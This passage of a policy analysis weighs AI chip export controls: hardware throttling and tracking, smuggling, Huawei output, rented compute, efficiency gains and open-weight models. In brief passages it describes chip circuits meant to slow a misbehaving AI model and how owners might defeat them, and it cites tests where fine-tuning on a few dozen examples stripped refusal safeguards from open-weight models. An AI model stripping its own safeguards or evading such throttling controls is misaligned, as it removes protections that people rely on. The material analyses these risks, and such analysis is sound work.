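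Some buyers fear that a chip that reports its location could also be shut down remotely. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes China's internet regulator as saying it had called Nvidia to a meeting over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites the bill's provision that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. This provision may reassure American allies more than Chinese buyers. According to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Beijing had already objected in July, when lawmakers moved to add the measures to the defense bill.

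### Limits built into new chips

Other proposals would let a government restrict how a chip works after its sale. Foster (2025) suggested time-limited licenses and circuitry that proves a chip's location in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A chip with an expired license would not work fully until its owner renewed the license. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would let buyers import more chips if the chips had features such as location checks and usage meters.

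A gentler method is to slow the chip down. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worked out how to do this through a chip's memory system. They aimed to restrain a misbehaving AI model, but the same circuits could slow a chip held by an unauthorized owner.

In a simulation, an A100 ran AI models in two phases, reading the user's text and then generating the answer. Cutting the cache, a small store of fast memory, to one-eighth of its size slowed the reading phase by up to 80% but hardly affected the answering phase. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond mainly slowed the answering phase. A government that wanted to slow both phases would need more than one control. The control circuits would be tiny, and performance would settle at the lower level within about 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.

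The researchers assumed that nobody could alter the circuits or reach them through software. That is a strong assumption when the owner has thousands of identical chips and plenty of time. A $1 million effort to defeat the limit on 10,000 chips would cost $100 a chip, compared with a purchase price of about $30,000. Nvidia's mining limiter failed in 15 months on much cheaper cards. Chip designers could do better with protections like the Xbox One's, but they would face better-funded attackers.

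These hardware limits would not help with chips already in use, since nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. Some checks could start much sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers policymakers measures chosen partly because they could be in place in about a year.

### Nvidia's hold over its customers

An AI chip can run existing software without an internet connection or help from its maker. Its owner may still want software updates, repairs and technical help. Reuters reported in 2025 that workshops in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that American rules barred from China, so owners don't always need Nvidia to fix a broken chip.

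Nvidia has more influence over customers who want to buy again. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia has begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips.

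These demands make Nvidia something like the chaperone in Kraakman's scheme, watching customers over a long relationship. The demands work because chips are in short supply and a neocloud can't easily get equivalent ones elsewhere. One reseller in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly install the software if that helped its customers get approved, though it worried about delays for honest buyers. A smuggler who buys once through a shell company has no such reason to cooperate.

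The software so far monitors only 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took to China in two years. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or which chips it covers. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and not on the H100s and H200s already in use.

### Old chips in a growing stock

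Barnett judges that tracking new chips is "considerably easier" than tracking those already sold. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. To find existing chips, a government would need sales records, which smuggled chips usually lack. It would also need access to military data centers, where officials may refuse to admit inspectors. Even if a government had listed every chip on its territory, it would struggle to prove to a rival that there were no others.

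Existing chips will soon be a small part of total AI computing capacity. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and owners keep all their old chips, today's chips will make up 40% of it in one year, 16% in two and 6% in three. Their share of the number of chips will be higher, because newer chips are faster.

Yet the number of old chips need not fall. Even if owners retired 10% of the remaining chips each year, about 365,000 of those 450,000 smuggled chips would still be working after two years. Ten thousand H100s could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in about two months. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by outside estimates, and 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed can do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

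Increasing computing power at home still helps a government that mainly wants to have more of it than a rival, but it does not help a government that wants to prevent anyone from training a certain kind of model.

Controlling the use of a finished model is even harder. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and to gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers. Without such a program, chips will probably keep spreading in absolute numbers, and Barnett thinks wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

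### Detectability and supplier dependence

Scored by the rules used for the 13 earlier controls, AI chips range from high to low on both features:

| Installation | Detectability | Supplier dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Data center with 10,000 chips | High | High, on the power company |
| Site with about 760 chips | Medium | Medium, on Nvidia for service and new chips |
| One server | Low | Low |
| Consumer graphics cards | Low | Low |

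The scores resemble those for bitcoin mining, where large farms were easy to find and cut off but small sites were not. Training a leading model takes far more chips than small installations hold, so the comparison suggests that controls would work better on training than on running models. If the Chip Security Act leads to reliable checks based on signal delay, even a single new server could be fairly easy to detect while it is connected to a network.

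Only the government of the country where a data center is located can order power companies to disconnect it. The United States could shut down a data center in Texas this way, but it would need Malaysia's help to shut down one in Malaysia. To shut down one in China, it would need help from the Chinese government, which its export rules are aimed at.

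## Ways to do without controlled chips

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can buy Chinese ones, rent Nvidia's abroad, or make do with older ones. It can also spread its training over many sites, train more efficiently, or download a model someone else has trained. How much these substitutes matter depends on what the control is for. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found it unclear whether the United States wanted to cap what Chinese AI can do, slow its progress, or just shape the conditions in which it develops.

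A government may control chips to keep its own companies ahead of a rival's, or to keep others from ever having AI that can do some particular thing, such as help make a biological weapon. A substitute that always arrives six months late leaves the companies' lead in place, but it gives others that capability after six months.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's projected output for the year is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

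The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making this memory in volume yet. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use slower, more ordinary memory instead.

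If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied that year would raise that share to only 11%. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls block its most important ways of improving.

The gap is smaller for running models, where memory speed often matters most. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, but memory speed per dollar is the same.

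The Chinese developer DeepSeek has acted in line with this difference. It tried to train a model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, and has no current plans to train on them. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026, so the installation may take a while. Some training on Huawei chips may be happening elsewhere. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site, possibly for ByteDance, with the power of about 123,000 H100s. The site's operator says it handles training work.

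These figures suggest that controls on chipmaking tools and memory help preserve an American lead. According to Epoch AI, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the figures also suggest that it would be hard to deny China the computing power to train large models. On paper, one year of Huawei's output equals 88 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each able to train a GPT-4-scale model in about two months.

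### Rented chips

An Nvidia chip in Malaysia is just as useful to a company in Beijing as one next door, apart from a slight delay. Tang and Tran called renting chips abroad a path of least resistance for companies that can't import them. In early November 2026, before the new American rule, Chinese developers were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they expected restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

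The rule seems to have affected business immediately. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. But the February deadline for existing customers has not passed, so these delays and cancellations don't yet show that Chinese companies have less computing power.

A company using just under the threshold of about 760 H200s could still train a GPT-4-scale model in about two years, with the chips running at 40% of their rated speed. If regulators count each data center separately, a company that rented just under the threshold in three of them could finish in less than nine months.

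Several of the specialists Tang and Tran consulted about this problem said that if a customer can split a job across ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower to catch it. Here the lower threshold would be about 76 H200s, or nine or ten servers. Cloud companies would then have to compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts, including those of universities and start-ups.

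Renting also helps a government that wants control, because a cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off at any time. Neither is possible with a chip in a warehouse in Shenzhen. Tang and Tran warn that tighter rules on renting could push companies toward buying and smuggling, and the government would then lose this advantage.

### Older chips and gaming cards

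Chips that are a generation or two old can still train strong models. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year. American data centers were already retiring their H200s. The Chinese government has let in few H200s so far, but it could decide to admit more much faster than it could build chip factories.

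Smuggled chips add to the supply, possibly by more than the earlier estimate of 450,000. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's finding that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as a million H100s.

Gaming cards are poorly suited to training large models because each has little memory and the connections between them are slow. They are much better at running small models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card match the performance of the best models within a year. Gaming cards therefore don't help anyone overtake the leader, but they can eventually provide capabilities that once required a data center.

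### Training at many sites

Chips that train a model together normally have to combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Slow connections limited clusters of ordinary computers in the 1990s for the same reason. Newer methods let the chips at each site take many steps before exchanging results with other sites.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each exchange between sites takes two bytes per parameter, or two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, each exchange takes about 27 minutes. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips are idle 99% of the time. If the sites exchange results every 500 steps, the chips work for 83 minutes between exchanges and are idle about a quarter of the time. A connection ten times faster would cut that to 3%. The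 model may learn a little less from each step when exchanges are less frequent, because the sites' copies of it diverge between exchanges.

Distributed training does little for a developer that is short of chips, because it doesn't reduce the total number needed. A company that needs 10,000 chips could split them among 14 sites of about 714 each, but it would still have to get all 10,000. Distributed training matters more to a government that wants to deny a capability by watching large data centers, because it makes scattered or hidden chips useful for a large training run.

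Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have or lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for unusual transfers. In the slower example, each site would send two terabytes roughly every two hours, which might stand out. But Barnett thinks capable adversaries could perhaps hide the traffic.

### More efficient training

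Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly reduction, which is too wide to be much use in planning a control.

The estimates at the two ends of the range measure different things. The 3-fold estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The 60-fold estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, where Barnett works. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training, which teach a model skills such as reasoning through problems.

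For each of several capability levels, the MIRI analysis identified the models that set a new record for the least compute, then measured how fast the record fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Individual rates ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and also objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold, well above the old figure of 3-fold.

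Better data would narrow the range, but companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and got a median of about 10-fold a year, but called the method quite unreliable. Its results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

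The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the progress came from a few changes that help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations.

#### From 10,000 chips to eight

Shrinking a training run from 10,000 chips to a single eight-chip server means cutting its compute by a factor of 1,250. If compute needs fall by a factor of a each year, and the chips and the length of the run stay the same, this takes

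ln(1,250) / ln(a)

years. The table also gives the time until the run needs only 760 chips, roughly the threshold in the November rule.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Years until 760 chips are enough | Years until 8 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 16-fold | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Better chips would shorten these times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. At the 3-fold rate, this growth would cut the wait from 6.5 years to 5.2 for a developer who can afford eight of today's chips. A developer could also train for a year instead of two months, which would require only a sixth as many chips at once.

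The effect of scale works in the other direction. An eight-chip server can do about 1.7 × 10²² operations in two months, far more than were used in the tiny run that gained only 20-fold, but nobody has shown that runs of that size gain as much as large ones. The fastest rates also depend partly on later developers training small models on the answers of a stronger one, which is possible only if somebody has already trained the stronger model.

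### Published weights

Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights, and anyone with the file can run the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, which makes the models "open-weight". A user who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to train one.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it because each answer requires little computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) the model learns from, while generating an answer takes about two per parameter for each token. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computing as generating 45 trillion tokens, which is far more than one office or laboratory would ever use.

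The minimum number of chips needed to run a model in practice depends mostly on memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Two servers with eight H200s each have more than enough memory for that and would cost about $600,000, compared with $350 million for 10,000 chips.

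A few chips are enough to run one copy of a model, but a popular service needs many. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organizations run the model on their own machines. The shortage of chips limited Moonshot's own service much more than it limited the spread of its model. Chip controls can still restrict how many copies of a model a rival runs at once, even when they can't stop it from running the model at all.

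A few copies of a model can do harm. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests in which a few dozen training examples removed such safeguards within minutes.

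#### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

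| Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, best American open model | 177 days | Raschka |
| General index, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

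The private tests probably measure general ability better, because developers can't tune their models to them. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, so they leave out any stronger models that companies haven't released.

The lag between open and closed models also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which it grows when companies develop a new kind of model and then shrinks again. Meta's Llama 2 scored only about half as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o. Companies could also stop publishing their best models, which would lengthen the lag, though they could not take back weights that people have already downloaded.

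### Efficiency and the lead

More efficient training also helps the companies with the most chips. If a new method lets everyone train with a third of the compute, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps that advantage and can use the savings to train a better model. This is the strongest reply to the claim that algorithmic progress makes chip controls pointless, but it only shows that controls can preserve a lead. The rival can still train a model as good as last year's best with fewer chips than before.

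Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of its richer rivals' compute could make up the difference. The company could invent better methods, but its rivals can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. It could also copy methods, but so can its rivals. Training on the answers of a rival's model is more promising, because this helps a company that is behind much more than one that is ahead. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it would shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it.

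The results so far fit that view. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. It is hard to say how much of this lead is due to chip controls, since American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

A lead in chips gives a shorter head start when progress is fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the compute behind the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year. Suppose both sides keep up that pace, efficiency improves 3-fold a year for both, and one side has a tenth of the other's compute. Each side's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the weaker side reaches the stronger side's present level in about 10 months. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, it takes about 5 months. The tenfold gap in compute remains in both cases,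 but faster progress leaves the leader less time to use each new capability before its rival has it too.

A short lead could still matter a lot if the leader can use its models to speed up its own research. Epoch AI expects this effect to grow over the next few years, and a company with more chips can run more copies of its models to do research.

### Scoring the substitutes

The scores below use the same rules for substitutes as the comparison of 13 earlier controls, including the five-year limit. Each column's total is its best score, because a developer can choose whichever substitute works best.

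| Substitute | For catching up with the leader | For reaching a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | Poor | Some |
| Rented chips | Some | Good |
| Older AI chips | Some | Some |
| Gaming cards | Poor | Some |
| Training at many sites | Poor | Some |
| More efficient training | Some | Good |
| Published weights | Some | Good |
| All substitutes | Some | Good |

Before November 2026, rented chips would have scored "good" for catching up, and they could again if the new rule proves easy to evade. More efficient training still scores "good" even at the slowest rate in the table above. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41 in five years.

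AI chips get the same score as the powerful computers of the 1990s if a government wants to preserve a lead, but they score as badly as the Clipper chip if it wants to deny a capability. The Clipper chip lost out to free encryption software, and published model weights resemble that software because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.

The right-hand column applies only if somebody has already trained a model with the relevant capability. Otherwise there are no weights to download or answers to copy, so a developer needs enough chips to train the first such model. Chip controls are a much more promising way to deny the capability at that stage, but they would have to cover every developer with enough chips, including those in the country that imposes the controls.
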